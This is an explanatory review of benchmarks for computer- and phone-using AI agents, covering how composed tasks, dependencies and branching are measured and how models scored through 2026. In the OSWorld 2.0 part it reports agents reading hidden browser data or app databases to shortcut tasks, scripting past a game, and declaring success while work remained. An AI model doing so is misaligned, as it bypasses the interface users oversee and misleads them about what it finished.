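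A language model then rewrites the separate instructions as one. Matching types don't guarantee a sensible task, so another model rated 2,000 composed tasks for realism, coherence and whether a checker could assess them. Chen, Lu and colleagues kept only tasks that got the top score on all three criteria. One rejected task required the agent to delete a screenshot and then copy it to another device. The researchers inspected 50 composed tasks by hand and found that 46 were fully correct and four had imprecise descriptions.

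A composed task counts as a success only if every checker of every subtask returns 1 on the final state. If a later subtask undoes the result of an earlier one, the whole task fails, even if the agent did both correctly.

Chen, Lu and colleagues describe the software as passing values on at run time. In their published examples, however, the instruction, which the agent sees at every step, already includes the file locations, even automatically generated names such as "tmp_fc578eb3.txt". In the wallpaper example, the agent has to brighten the picture first, but it doesn't have to remember anything about it, and the command that sets the wallpaper is the same whatever the picture looks like. JarvisGUI therefore mainly tests whether agents can use results that are stored on a device or moved between devices, and provides little evidence about whether they can remember values.

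### What the agents did on JarvisGUI

The benchmark has three sets of 50 composed tasks. One set has dependent subtasks on a single device, one has independent subtasks on several devices, and one has dependent subtasks on several devices.

Chen, Lu and colleagues tested six models, using each only to locate the place to click or scroll. In every run, the same general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, processed the screens of all three devices and chose the next action. The table gives whole-task success first and subtask success second.

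| Model that located the clicks | One device, dependent | Several devices, independent | Several devices, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-Ground | 4% / 23.2% | 0% / 24% | 0% / 9.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 14% / 28.8% | 4% / 28% | 0% / 8.8% |
| MAI-UI | 8% / 24% | 4% / 27% | 0% / 6.5% |
| GUI-Owl | 12% / 28.8% | 8% / 29% | 2% / 6.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10% / 24% | 2% / 28% | 0% / 10.1% |
| HOLO2 | 16% / 28% | 6% / 26% | 2% / 10.6% |

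HOLO2 did best overall, but its whole-task results amount to only eight, three and one completed tasks out of 50.

In one failed run, the agent had to send a file from the computer to the phone, edit it there and send it back. It opened Chrome on the computer, which was only the first step of the upload, then moved to the phone and looked for the file. This resembles inventing a value, except that the agent wrongly assumed the transfer had already happened.

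The set-up may have encouraged such mistakes. The planning model's history consisted of the short plans it had written at earlier steps and some error messages, without the old screenshots. The model could later mistake a plan such as "I need to upload the file" for a completed action, although the prompt did warn that earlier steps might have failed.

### Do the results show that dependencies are the problem?

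Chen, Lu and colleagues take the results as evidence that dependencies make tasks harder. They write that agents did consistently worse on single-device dependent tasks than on "independent or atomic tasks". The comparison with atomic tasks is correct, as HOLO2 completed 42.4% of those and 16% of the single-device dependent tasks. But a composed task also involves more work than an atomic one, so this comparison can't show that the dependency caused the drop.

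All six models tested on JarvisGUI completed fewer of its independent tasks than of its single-device dependent tasks. The independent tasks all use several devices, so this result doesn't show that dependence lowers whole-task success. Subtask success was slightly higher on the independent set for four models and slightly lower for two.

Subtask success also fell when the subtasks were independent. HOLO2 completed 42.4% of the single tasks when it received them alone, but only 26% of the subtasks in the independent set and 28% in the single-device dependent set. The mix of platforms may account for some of this drop, since HOLO2 completed 60.7% of the single tasks on Ubuntu and 15.8% on Windows. But the drop was similar in both sets, so there is no sign that dependencies on one device did much additional harm.

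The strongest evidence for the paper's interpretation is the set of tasks with dependencies across devices, where every model did far worse. The independent set also uses several devices, so comparing the two controls for that, but two other things differ between them.

One difference between the sets is the length of their tasks. The published rates and totals imply that the independent set contains 100 subtasks (2 per task), the dependent set on one device 125 (2.5 per task), and the dependent set across devices 217 (4.3 per task). Chen, Lu and colleagues found that on a single device, success on composed tasks dropped to near zero at four or more subtasks. On that evidence, agents would have completed very few tasks of this length even without a second device.

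The other is file transfer. The benchmark contains 65 transfer subtasks, which are designed to link dependent tasks on different devices. They make up about 30% of the subtasks in that set and have no counterpart in the other two sets. Transferring a file is difficult in itself, because the agent has to open a file server in a browser, log in, upload the file, and then download it on the other device.

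Transfers don't explain the whole drop in subtask success, though. HOLO2 completed 23 of the 217 subtasks in this set. Even if all 23 were ordinary subtasks, that would be only 15% of the 152 ordinary ones, compared with 26% in the independent set. A failed transfer may well have made later subtasks impossible, which would be a real effect of dependence. But Chen, Lu and colleagues capped runs at 50 steps, so the longer tasks also left fewer steps for each subtask.

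The task sets are too small to support much more than this. The paper's appendix gives confidence intervals only for all 150 composed tasks together. HOLO2's overall rate of 8% has a 95% interval from 4% to 12.7%. Its Wilson intervals for the separate sets overlap, at roughly 8% to 29% for dependent tasks on one device, 2% to 16% for independent tasks on several devices, and 0.4% to 10% for dependent tasks on several devices. The first two sets came out in the same order for all six models, but the models shared a planner and a set of tasks, so they aren't six independent confirmations.

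The appendix also reports tests of HOLO2 with other planners. With Kimi K2.6, whole-task success rose to 22% on dependent single-device tasks and 10% on independent multi-device tasks, but stayed at 2% on dependent multi-device tasks. Llama 4 Maverick scored near zero on all task types because it often failed to write its actions in the required format, so its result can't be used to judge the effect of dependencies. The pattern therefore holds for two planners, neither of which is among the strongest models of late 2026.

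A fourth set, with independent subtasks on one device and otherwise matched to the dependent ones, would make the comparison much more informative.

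## Conditional instructions and other dependency shapes

A composed task with three or more subtasks can contain several dependencies, and both their number and arrangement matter. Researchers draw the arrangement as a directed acyclic graph, with subtasks as nodes and each dependency as an arrow from the earlier subtask to the later one. "Acyclic" means that the arrows can't form a loop, because a subtask in a loop would have to wait for its own result.

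### What each shape asks of an agent

In a chain, each subtask needs the result of the one before it, so only one order works. An example is "Find the restaurant's name in my messages, look up its phone number in the map app, and save the number as a contact." The agent can forget the name once it has the number, but a wrong name at the start makes every later step wrong.

A later step can also depend on several parallel parts, as in "Look up the train's departure time and the hotel's address, then send both to my sister". The agent can do the two look-ups in either order, but must keep the first result while it works on the second.

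Separate agents could also do the two look-ups at the same time. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) describes a system in which a planner distributes subtasks among five workers. The system completed 46.4% of 233 tasks overall. It completed 54.9% of the online shopping tasks, whose parts can run on separate workers, but only 10.0% of the tasks whose parts had to edit one shared document. The two groups differ in content as well as in how their parts are linked, so this only suggests that the difficulty lies in bringing the parts together.

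In a branching instruction such as "If it rains tomorrow, message Ana, otherwise book the court", the agent must check the forecast, do the subtask that matches it, and leave the other undone. An agent that carries out everything the instruction mentions will do well on chains but badly on branches.

Nested tasks put one structure inside another: "If it rains tomorrow, check the indoor court and book it if it's free. If it stays dry, book the outdoor court." This instruction has three possible outcomes. If it rains and the indoor court is full, the agent must book nothing.

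### CRAB: checking the nodes of a graph

*CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark built around such graphs. It has 120 tasks on an Android emulator and an Ubuntu desktop, and 18 of them use both. Each node holds a device, an instruction and a checker. Xu and colleagues drew an arrow between two subtasks when the output of one could be an input to the other, much as JarvisGUI later did with its typed slots.

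Each subtask has between one and four checkpoints, which are yes-or-no tests of the device's state. A checkpoint with no arrows leading into it is active from the start. Any other checkpoint becomes active once every checkpoint with an arrow leading into it has passed. The program tests all active checkpoints after each of the agent's actions. In the train and hotel example, the checkpoints for both look-ups would be active from the start and could pass in either order. The checkpoint for the message would become active only after both had passed.

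The program can therefore record which parts an agent finished, and after which action, without requiring a particular sequence of actions. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent that downloads an installer but fails to install the application gets more credit than one that never looks for the installer.

CRAB reports the completion ratio, the share of checkpoints passed, alongside the success rate. A single GPT-4o agent completed 14.17% of the tasks and passed 38.01% of the checkpoints. A team of GPT-4o agents, one per device, had the same success rate but a completion ratio of 33.34%. Xu and colleagues present this as a difference that the success rate misses, but a gap of under five points on 120 tasks could be due to chance. The agents had only 15 turns per task, and the single agent used all of them on 55.83% of the tasks.

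CRAB's graph suits chains and parallel parts better than branches. A task succeeds only if every checkpoint passes, so the graph can't represent "either message Ana or book the court". A designer would have to work out which branch is correct in the prepared situation and include only that one. Prohibitions would also be hard to include, because a checkpoint for "the court is not booked" would pass before the agent had done anything.

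*AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to commercial phone apps, whose data a program often can't read. An AI judge checks the screenshots for milestones, ten steps at a time. Some milestones have a fixed order, such as checking a schedule before notifying someone of it. Others, such as filtering products by price and by brand, can come in either order.

### DAC-Bench and its four structures

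*DAC-Bench* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) is a phone benchmark that focuses on decisions. It contains 830 recorded episodes with 11,345 actions in 35 Android and iOS apps. Its composed tasks are sequential (labelled "chain" in the data files), conjunctive ("and"), conditional ("selection") or hierarchical ("nested").

The same four labels appear in ComplexBench, an earlier test of how language models follow written instructions, presented in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024). The table pairs slightly shortened examples from that paper with invented phone instructions of a similar shape.

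| DAC-Bench structure | Written example from ComplexBench | Similar phone instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential (chain) | Introduce the "Mona Lisa": first its year, then its background, then its impact | Find a restaurant's name in a message, then look up its number |
| Conjunctive (and) | Summarise the news in bullet points and in under 100 words | Set an alarm and turn on WiFi |
| Conditional (selection) | Describe a painting in English if it contains an animal, otherwise in Chinese | Message Ana if it rains, otherwise book the court |
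| Hierarchical (nested) | Judge whether a comment is positive; if it's negative, find the reason and respond according to that reason | If it rains, book the indoor court if it's free; if it's dry, book the outdoor one |

These labels don't correspond exactly to those of UI-NEXUS. Wen and colleagues allow a later task in a chain to depend on the output of an earlier one but don't require it, so a "chain" could be a simple concatenation with a fixed order.

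#### Measuring progress with a common subsequence

DAC-Bench adds two measures to the usual step-by-step comparison with a recording. The first is a weighted longest common subsequence. A common subsequence is a list of actions that occur in both the recording and the agent's run in the same order, though other actions may come in between. Suppose the recording and the agent's run are as follows:

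- Recording: open Weather, tap Tomorrow, open Messages, tap Ana, type, send.
- Agent: open Weather, open Messages, tap Ana, scroll, type, send.

Comparing the two position by position gives three matches out of six, because the skipped tap shifts the next actions out of place. The longest common subsequence has five actions: open Weather, open Messages, tap Ana, type, send. A program finds its length by comparing ever longer beginnings of the two lists. If L(i, j) is the length for the first i recorded actions and the first j actions of the agent, then

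L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if action i matches action j, and otherwise the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1),

starting from zero when either list is empty. Without weights, the agent would score 5/6, or 83%. Zhang and colleagues use weights to make the measure sensitive to length. An unweighted share can't tell one match out of two from ten out of twenty, although the second agent has got through much more work.

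The agent in this example skipped the tap that opens tomorrow's forecast, so it decided without the fact it needed. It would still score 83%, because a measure of overlap gives little weight to a decision that takes only one of six actions.

The measure also depends on the order of actions, which is a drawback for conjunctive tasks. Suppose the recording sets an alarm in three actions and then turns on WiFi in three. An agent that does the same six actions but starts with WiFi has a longest common subsequence of three with the recording. It would score 50% despite completing the task perfectly, but 100% under CRAB's graph.

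#### Measuring the decision

The second measure, decision accuracy, shows whether the agent took the correct branch. The data for conditional and hierarchical episodes list each branch's steps in order and mark where the branch steps occur, so a program can score them separately from the rest.

The seven agents that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 38% branch accuracy. This shows that the agents failed more often than not to get through the branches as required, but not that they chose worse than chance. Comparing the score with the 50% expected from random choice between two branches is valid only if it covers just those cases in which the agent reached the decision and took one of the two. If a run that goes wrong earlier also counts as a wrong decision, an agent that reaches the decision 60% of the time and then chooses correctly 63% of the time would score 38%. If the agent must also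 match the recorded tap, choosing the correct branch but pressing a different valid button would count as an error.

Success rates fell below 5% on tasks of six to eight steps. The average episode has 13.7 actions, so if a step means one action, these were fairly short tasks. Because errors accumulate, an agent with an independent 65% chance of matching the recording at each step would match all of a seven-step task only 4.9% of the time.

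#### Valid routes that a recording leaves out

Some of those mismatches may have been correct actions. In *Modular and Multi-Path-Aware Offline Benchmarking for Mobile GUI Agents*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had people mark every valid action at each step of 508 recorded phone tasks. They found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step. Accepting only the recorded action lowered agents' success rates by up to 16.09 percentage points, and the largest drop cut that agent's rate by about half. They didn't study DAC-Bench, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

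Listing alternatives at each step helps less when whole subtasks can be done in a different order. Im and colleagues' method shows the agent the next recorded screen whichever valid action it chose, and rewrites its history as if it had taken the recorded action. If the recording opens Clock first, an agent that opens Settings might get credit for that action, but it would then see the Clock app. The replay version of Cao and colleagues' benchmark also includes recorded alternatives, but only detours of up to three steps.

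Replay also hides the effects of taking the wrong branch, because the next recorded screen comes from the correct branch and shows the agent which one it should have taken.

### One instruction in two worlds

Live tests avoid these problems, but they can miss a wrong decision for another reason. Suppose a researcher tells an agent, "If it rains tomorrow, message Ana, otherwise book the court," and the phone's weather app forecasts a dry day. When the run ends, the checker looks for a booking. An agent that books the court without opening the weather app will pass, because its booking is identical to the one a careful agent would make.

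Current benchmarks commonly check only the end state. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, scores the state in which the agent leaves the desktop. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) instructs an AI judge to ignore intermediate progress and add no requirements beyond the instruction. This is reasonable for most tasks, but as *ProBench*, a phone benchmark, points out, the last few screens don't always show all the critical information. Here the forecast has left the screen long before the check runs.

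To detect this, the researcher can run the task again with rain in the forecast and everything else unchanged, and count a success only if the agent gets both versions right. This applies the earlier test for a dependency to the agent's behaviour.

| What the agent does | Dry version | Rainy version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the forecast and follows it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Always books the court | Pass | Fail | Fail |
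| Always messages Ana | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Does both | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Picks one at random | Passes 50% of the time | Passes 50% of the time | Passes 25% of the time |

The row for an agent that does both is correct only if the checker also looks for the action that shouldn't have happened. A checker that looks only for the booking in the dry version and only for the message in the rainy version would pass this agent in both versions.

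Wen and colleagues ran into the same problem with written instructions. Their annotators had made the first of two branches correct about 70% of the time, so a model could have chosen the right branch that often by always taking the first. They rewrote the conditions until each position was correct equally often. They also added a "coherent test", which groups the versions of a condition and gives credit only if a model handles every version in the group. On nested conditions, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of these groups. GPT-4 is now old, and groups with more versions are harder to pass by luck, but the test can be applied directly to phone agents.

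In both versions, the researcher should make today's weather differ from tomorrow's, because otherwise an agent that reads the wrong day still passes. A forecast of "50% chance of rain" would leave the correct branch unclear. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in a simulated organisation, requires a check to fail the behaviour it is meant to catch and the run to put the agent in the relevant situation. For its monitoring tasks, *SentinelBench* (2026) lists the necessary actions for each task that requires the agent to look something up, and verifies that an agent can't pass without taking them. For the court instruction, a researcher could write a script that books the court without opening the weather app, and confirm that it fails the rainy version.

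Ordered milestones, as in AndroidLens, require only one run, because a judge could check that the forecast appeared on screen before the booking. However, an agent might pass by opening the forecast and then ignoring it. The judge might also fail an agent that read the forecast from a home-screen widget, if the milestone names a page in the weather app. Running both versions handles both cases correctly but takes twice as many runs.

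It also requires control over the forecast, which a researcher has in a simulated weather app but not in a commercial one. Xu and colleagues handled changing information by having the checker fetch the current value at evaluation time. For the court instruction, such a checker could determine which branch was correct that day, but it could test the other branch only when the weather changed.

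## Tasks in which the linking information must be worked out

In a deep dive, the agent has to work out the information that links the subtasks. For example, it might have to use a group's messages to find a time when everyone is free, then set an alarm for that time.

### The reasoning function

Guo and colleagues represent this derivation with a reasoning function:

F: S × G → I

S is the set of possible device states, G is the set of possible goals, and I is intermediate information that guides the agent's later actions. In the alarm example, the state includes the group's messages, the goal is to find a time that suits everyone, and F might return 4:30.

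The definition of a deep dive separates it from copying by calling the information "latent", meaning that it appears nowhere on the device until the agent derives it. The formula alone doesn't make this distinction, because reading 3:00 in Anna's message also turns a state and a goal into a piece of information.

F also takes only the current state as input. Guo and colleagues describe a state as something like a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which usually covers one screen. If the messages fill three screens, no single state contains enough information to find the time. A more accurate function would take everything the agent has seen so far, F(s₁, …, sₜ, g). A deep dive can therefore test memory as well as reasoning, since the agent has to remember the first person's free hours while it looks for the last person's.

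Guo and colleagues defined a deep dive more loosely when they asked language models to propose more tasks, calling it "a semantically dense task requiring exploration within a single app or context". A long search through one app's menus would fit that description without requiring the agent to derive anything. They edited the proposals afterwards, but some tasks labeled deep dives may still fit only the looser definition.

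### Adding up a month's expenses

Suppose a user writes, "Add up my October expenses by category and text Sam the largest total." The expense app shows the four newest entries on its home screen and the rest only in a full list.

| Date | Category | Amount | Where the entry appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Transport | 40 | Home screen and full list |
| 28 October | Food | 35 | Home screen and full list |
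| 27 October | Transport | 30 | Home screen and full list |
| 25 October | Food | 20 | Home screen and full list |
| 19 October | Clothes | 90 | Full list only |
| 14 October | Food | 45 | Full list only |
| 9 October | Food | 30 | Full list only |
| 3 October | Transport | 15 | Full list only |
| 29 September | Transport | 60 | Full list only |

The agent first has to find all the October entries. Some agents instead used whatever information they saw first, which Guo and colleagues call greedy information collection. These agents read only the first page of a document, looked only at the thumbnail of a detailed image, or relied on the short preview on an expense app's home screen. An agent can easily mistake such a preview for the complete list.

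The agent then has to read the date, category and amount of each entry, and stop when it reaches September. After that it has to do the sums, which requires reasoning rather than actions on the device. Guo and colleagues saw agents keep tapping and scrolling to no effect at this point instead of pausing to reason. Their scheduler, AGENT-NEXUS, therefore has a separate type of subtask in which a general-purpose model reasons about what is on the screen without acting on the device. The scheduler stores the result for later subtasks.

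Once the agent has the answer, it has to carry it to the messaging app, as in any context transition, and send it to Sam. The agent can fail at this step even if its answer is correct. Guo and colleagues found that agents, especially OS-Atlas and UI-TARS, sometimes wrote down an intention and then took an action that didn't match it.

The entries above are invented, and the amounts are chosen so that different mistakes lead to different messages:

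| Message to Sam | What the agent probably did |
|---|---|
| Food, 130 | Completed every stage correctly |
| Transport, 70 | Added up only the entries on the home screen |
| Clothes, 90 | Chose the largest single expense instead of the largest total |
| Transport, 145 | Included the September entry |
| Anything else | Misread an entry, made an arithmetic error or invented a value |

If the test data were chosen less carefully, an agent could produce the right message by the wrong method. For example, an agent that never opened the full list would pass if food were also the largest category in the preview and the instruction asked only for the category's name.

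### Copying, comparing and calculating

A practical test for telling a deep dive from an ordinary context transition is whether a text search of everything the device can display would find the value the agent needs. Copying a price from a shop to a message is a context transition, because the search would find the price. If the agent has to average twenty prices, the search would find the result only by coincidence, so the task is a deep dive.

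Picking the lower of two prices falls between copying and a deep dive. The text search suggests copying, because the price appears on the screen, while the formula suggests a deep dive, because the agent has to compare two prices to know which one to use. One example is the UI-NEXUS task of ordering coffee on the cheaper of two delivery apps. Counting it as a deep dive seems right, but it is a weak test of reasoning. If either app is equally likely to be cheaper, an agent that opens only one of them will choose correctly half the time. A task that requires the average of twenty prices is a stronger test, because an agent is very unlikely to guess the answer.

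Very small derivations are also hard to classify. If Anna writes "let's meet tomorrow at 3", the agent has to work out the date from her message and today's date before it can create a calendar event, yet few people would call this a deep dive. The task differs from a deep dive in degree, and a benchmark could report that difference by stating how many items the agent must collect for each task and how many operations it must perform on them.

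Whether a task requires reasoning also depends on the app. Many expense apps have a page that shows the total for each category. An agent that opens this page only has to copy the top line, so the same instruction becomes an ordinary context transition. Similarly, an agent asked to "find the cheapest of these twenty" can sort a shop's results by price. These are sensible ways to use a phone, and a checker shouldn't penalise them. But a researcher who wants to test reasoning has to choose a quantity that the app doesn't calculate, such as total spending on food excluding meals with colleagues.

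Desktop agents can often also write a short program to do the arithmetic, but they still have to collect the right entries and decide what to calculate.

### Missing results for phones

UI-NEXUS provides little evidence about how hard deep dives are. Guo and colleagues report success rates for groups of apps but not for deep dives alone, and they left deep dives out of the experiment in which agents received the subtasks one at a time. They don't explain why, but a researcher who splits a deep dive into subtasks may end up doing the reasoning for the agent. If the last instruction is "text Sam 'Food, 130'", the agent no longer has to work out what to send, which is the hardest part of the task.

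Subtraction gives a rough estimate of M3A's success rate on deep dives. The published percentages imply that the experiment covered 20 independent sequences and 15 context transitions, which would leave 15 deep dives among the 50 tasks of UI-NEXUS-ANCHOR. M3A completed 25 of the 50 tasks and 20 of the 35 in the experiment, so it would have completed 5 of the 15 deep dives, or 33%, compared with 55% of independent sequences and 60% of context transitions. However, the same calculation for UI-TARS gives minus one deep dive, because it completed 3 of the 50 tasks but 4 of the 35. The two sets of results can't come from the same runs, so the estimate for M3A is unreliable too.

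### Office work written as whole tasks

Adding up expenses mainly requires an agent to work out one piece of information, while ordinary office work can require it to work out many. *OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026, is the fullest desktop test of such work. Some of its 108 long tasks are difficult mainly because they involve editing video or reconstructing a mechanical part from a drawing, rather than because there is a lot to work out. Overall, 64.8% of the tasks require at least two apps or services.

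The designers wrote each task as a whole instead of assembling it from shorter ones. They left much of the necessary information out of the instructions and put it in files, messages and old records, where an office worker would have to look for it.

A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and documentation. Two people then did each task from start to finish, and several AI agents attempted it. These trials helped the designers find unclear instructions and scoring faults. The designers built or hosted 31 websites for the tasks, including imitations of Gmail and Slack, so that the checker can read what the agent left there. The checker tests the final state against about 27 checkpoints per task on average. The checkpoints decided by an AI judge account for only 11.5% of the total score.

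### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

In the example that *OSWorld 2.0* describes in most detail, a user has attended NeurIPS, an AI conference, and given a talk at Stanford. The agent has to claim the costs through the employer's expense system. At the start, the reimbursement policy is open in a word processor, and the user's email, bank account and expense system are open in a browser.

The published run took 493 steps, seven short of the limit:

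- By step 9, the agent had reached the part of the policy that lists an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for flights to a conference.
- At step 102, it opened an Airbnb receipt that listed $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99.
- At step 139, it went to the expense system to open an old report, which contained the user's employee number and cost centre. Neither was in the instruction or the emails.
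- At step 249, it filtered the bank transactions by "Travel" and compared the four remaining charges with the receipts.
- At step 274, it ran a short program that put screenshots of the evidence into three documents to attach.
- At step 290, it began to fill in the new claim, which it submitted at step 492.

The claim scored 0.76 out of 1. The agent had entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments, so the task didn't count as complete.

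This workflow mixes what UI-NEXUS calls context transitions and deep dives. The agent copies the employee number from the old report and the total from the receipt, though it has to pick the total out of several amounts. It derives the account code by deciding which of the policy's categories an expense belongs to, and it checks the bank charges by comparing records. The bank's filter reduces the comparing the agent has to do, much as a category total would reduce its work in the expense app.

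The distance between the steps makes all of this harder. The agent read the account codes around step 9 and didn't start the form that needed them until step 290. It could have reopened the policy, but only if it detected that it was no longer recalling the codes correctly.

### Which difficulty stopped the agent?

*OSWorld 2.0* tags each task with one or more of ten kinds of difficulty. Two of the tags are close to deep dives. Cross-source reasoning, on 46 tasks, means reconciling facts from several independent sources, such as a receipt, a bank statement and a policy. Implicit-state inference, on 43 tasks, means the agent needs information that is neither in the instruction nor in any single obvious place.

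The second tag covers more than deep dives. It also covers the employee number in the reimbursement task, where the agent has to infer where to look but can copy the number once it finds the old report. Adding up the benchmark's tags therefore does not give the number of deep dives.

A tag also doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent might fail the reimbursement task because it can't attach a file, without ever getting the account codes wrong. The designers therefore examined runs by three models and gave each run a label for each of the task's tags:

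- Handled: the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, possibly with a workaround that suited the task.
- Blocked: the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- Untested: the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it.

In one task, GPT-5.5 compared a schedule in email attachments with the user's calendar, added the required events and removed only the personal events that clashed with them. The label for cross-source reasoning was Handled. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 found that a financial certificate for a visa application showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, and asked the user for a corrected one. This was also labelled Handled, although the run lost points because of a scoring fault. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game by inserting a script that monitored the screen and pressed the keys.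 The label was Untested because the agent had avoided the fast reactions that the game was meant to test.

These labels are more informative than a success rate, but assigning them takes judgment. In the expense example, a grader could treat opening the app's page of category totals as a suitable workaround and label it Handled, or as a shortcut past the arithmetic and label it Untested. The Untested label also doesn't distinguish an agent that found a clever shortcut from one that got stuck on the first screen.

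GPT-5.5 took shortcuts in 16 of the 108 tasks by reading hidden browser data or an app's internal database, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14. An agent that did this with the expense app might get every entry at once and never have to choose between the preview and the full list. *OSWorld 2.0* classes this behaviour as unsafe because the agent bypasses the interface the user sees.

### Scores in June 2026

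The best agent in the original tests was Claude Opus 4.8, set to its highest reasoning level and allowed to take several actions per step. It completed only 20.6% of the tasks, but its partial score was 54.8%. The research group Epoch AI describes the partial score as the average share of checkpoints passed per task.

*OSWorld 2.0* also compares completion with the time a person would need, though only for four other models. On the 25 tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 completed 24% and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20%. Neither completed any of the 17 tasks that would take 163 minutes or more, nor did Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M3. With only 17 tasks, an agent with a 10% chance on each would still fail all of them about one time in six. But completion also declined with length among the shorter tasks.

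The limit of 500 steps doesn't explain GPT-5.5's failures on the longest tasks. Its completion rate was about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500, and a review of its 108 runs found that steps or time had seriously restricted only one. A more common problem, as with the phone agents that read only a preview, was stopping too soon. In 90 of the runs, GPT-5.5 finished or declared success while important work or unresolved doubts remained. GPT-5.5 itself assigned these labels, and people checked them. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 86.

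Was it the hidden information that made the tasks hard? *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents are weakest when they have to recover or keep track of information that the instruction doesn't provide, and names implicit-state inference as one of the lowest-scoring difficulties. The average partial scores don't clearly support this:

| Model | All tasks | Cross-source reasoning | Implicit-state inference |
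|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 52.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 21.5% | 26.3% | 24.1% |

All five models scored above their own average on tasks that required cross-source reasoning. On implicit-state inference, three scored above their average and two below. Several other tags had lower scores, including the one for tasks that require following a tutorial.

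The designers warn against reading too much into these scores, because an agent can lose points for reasons unrelated to a tag, and they treat the labelled runs as better evidence. That is reasonable, since an agent could earn half the points on a task and still fail it because of one missing fact. But judging by the scores, tasks with hidden or scattered information weren't unusually hard for this benchmark, whose other tasks include editing videos and closing pop-ups that move around the screen.

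### Models released since

Scores have risen quickly, but the newer ones are harder to compare. When Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) was last updated, on 3 September, the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. Most later results come from the companies that make the models or from partners in the benchmark.

Steel.dev, a website that tracks these results, lists two runs by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark. In those runs, Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks and had a partial score of 68.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3% and had a partial score of 62.7%. The highest completion rate on the site is 41.7%, for Claude Fable 5.1, which had a partial score of 77.9%. Anthropic ran that test itself and changed some of the tasks and the grading.

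The newest result is for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model had a partial score of 89.3% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 54.8% from June. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on the new version, 5.6 points above its earlier result. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 points above the 72.6% that OpenAI reported for it on *OSWorld 2.0*. The change of version and test conditions may therefore have added several points. But that would explain only a small part of the rise since June, and the newest agents clearly do much more of this work correctly.

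It is less clear how often agents finish the whole task, because Anthropic gives only partial scores for the new version. Claude Fable 5.2 probably completes more tasks than the 41.7% reported for its predecessor, but a partial score of 89.3% could still mean that many tasks each contain a small error. The failures on the longest tasks also date from June, and an agent that completes twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.8 did may well complete some of those tasks.

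### The cost of realism

The ten tags appear 290 times across the 108 tasks, an average of 2.7 per task. The reimbursement task involves following a written policy, reconciling several sources, finding hidden information, reacting to an email that arrives partway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency. If an agent does badly on it, a researcher can't remove one of these difficulties and see whether the score improves.

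Comparing groups of tasks doesn't solve this problem, because tasks that require cross-source reasoning also differ from the others in their apps, length and other tags, and 108 tasks are too few to separate these influences. Even a short task can be hard for an unrelated reason. Among tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents (five models averaged less than 0.3 on them). *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this mainly to demands on perception and timing, such as clicking on a moving pop-up.

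The expense task is much easier to vary. Without changing the instruction, a researcher could show the category totals on the home screen, fit all the entries on one screen, or increase their number from eight to eighty. If an agent succeeds when the app shows the totals but fails when all the entries fit on one screen, its problem is probably the calculation. If it succeeds once the entries fit on one screen, its problem is more likely collecting or remembering them.

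However, such a simple task may leave out what makes real work difficult. The designers found that AI-generated tasks often came with unrealistic files. The Airbnb receipt contains several plausible amounts, and an agent that adds up a tidy list perfectly might still choose the wrong one. An agent might also remember an account code for ten steps but lose it over the 281 steps between the policy and the form, a problem that only a long workflow can reveal.

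The completion rate on realistic workflows is therefore more relevant to someone deciding whether to give an agent a reimbursement claim, while controlled tasks are better for finding out why agents fail. Researchers could combine the two by making a few variants of the same workflow, for example one with the employee number in the instruction and another with the account codes. The files, websites and most of the checkpoints could stay the same, so each variant should cost much less to make than a new task. The main expense would be the extra runs, since Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in the June tests.

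## Long desktop tasks assembled from short ones

Writing long tasks by hand, as was done for *OSWorld 2.0*, takes a lot of work. An easier method is to join existing short tasks. ChainWorld, which Siu and colleagues published in June 2026, does this with tasks from the original OSWorld. Each chain contains two to four of these tasks in a fixed order, with their original checkers. There are plenty of possible combinations, but many would break at least one of the tasks they contain.

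### How joining tasks can break them

In OSWorld, Xie and colleagues gave each task a configuration file with its own snapshot, set-up actions and checker. Some checkers need a further step first, such as saving a file or bringing a window to the front. All of this assumes that the agent does one task on a freshly prepared desktop. When two tasks share a desktop, several things can go wrong:

- **Different snapshots.** If the second task starts from another snapshot, restoring it erases the agent's work on the first.
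- **Lost files or settings.** One OSWorld task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser. A later task that relied on being signed in to Amazon would then fail. An earlier task can also delete a file or close a program that a later one needs.
- **Unclear references.** "Make the title in this document bold" is clear when one document is open and ambiguous when two are.
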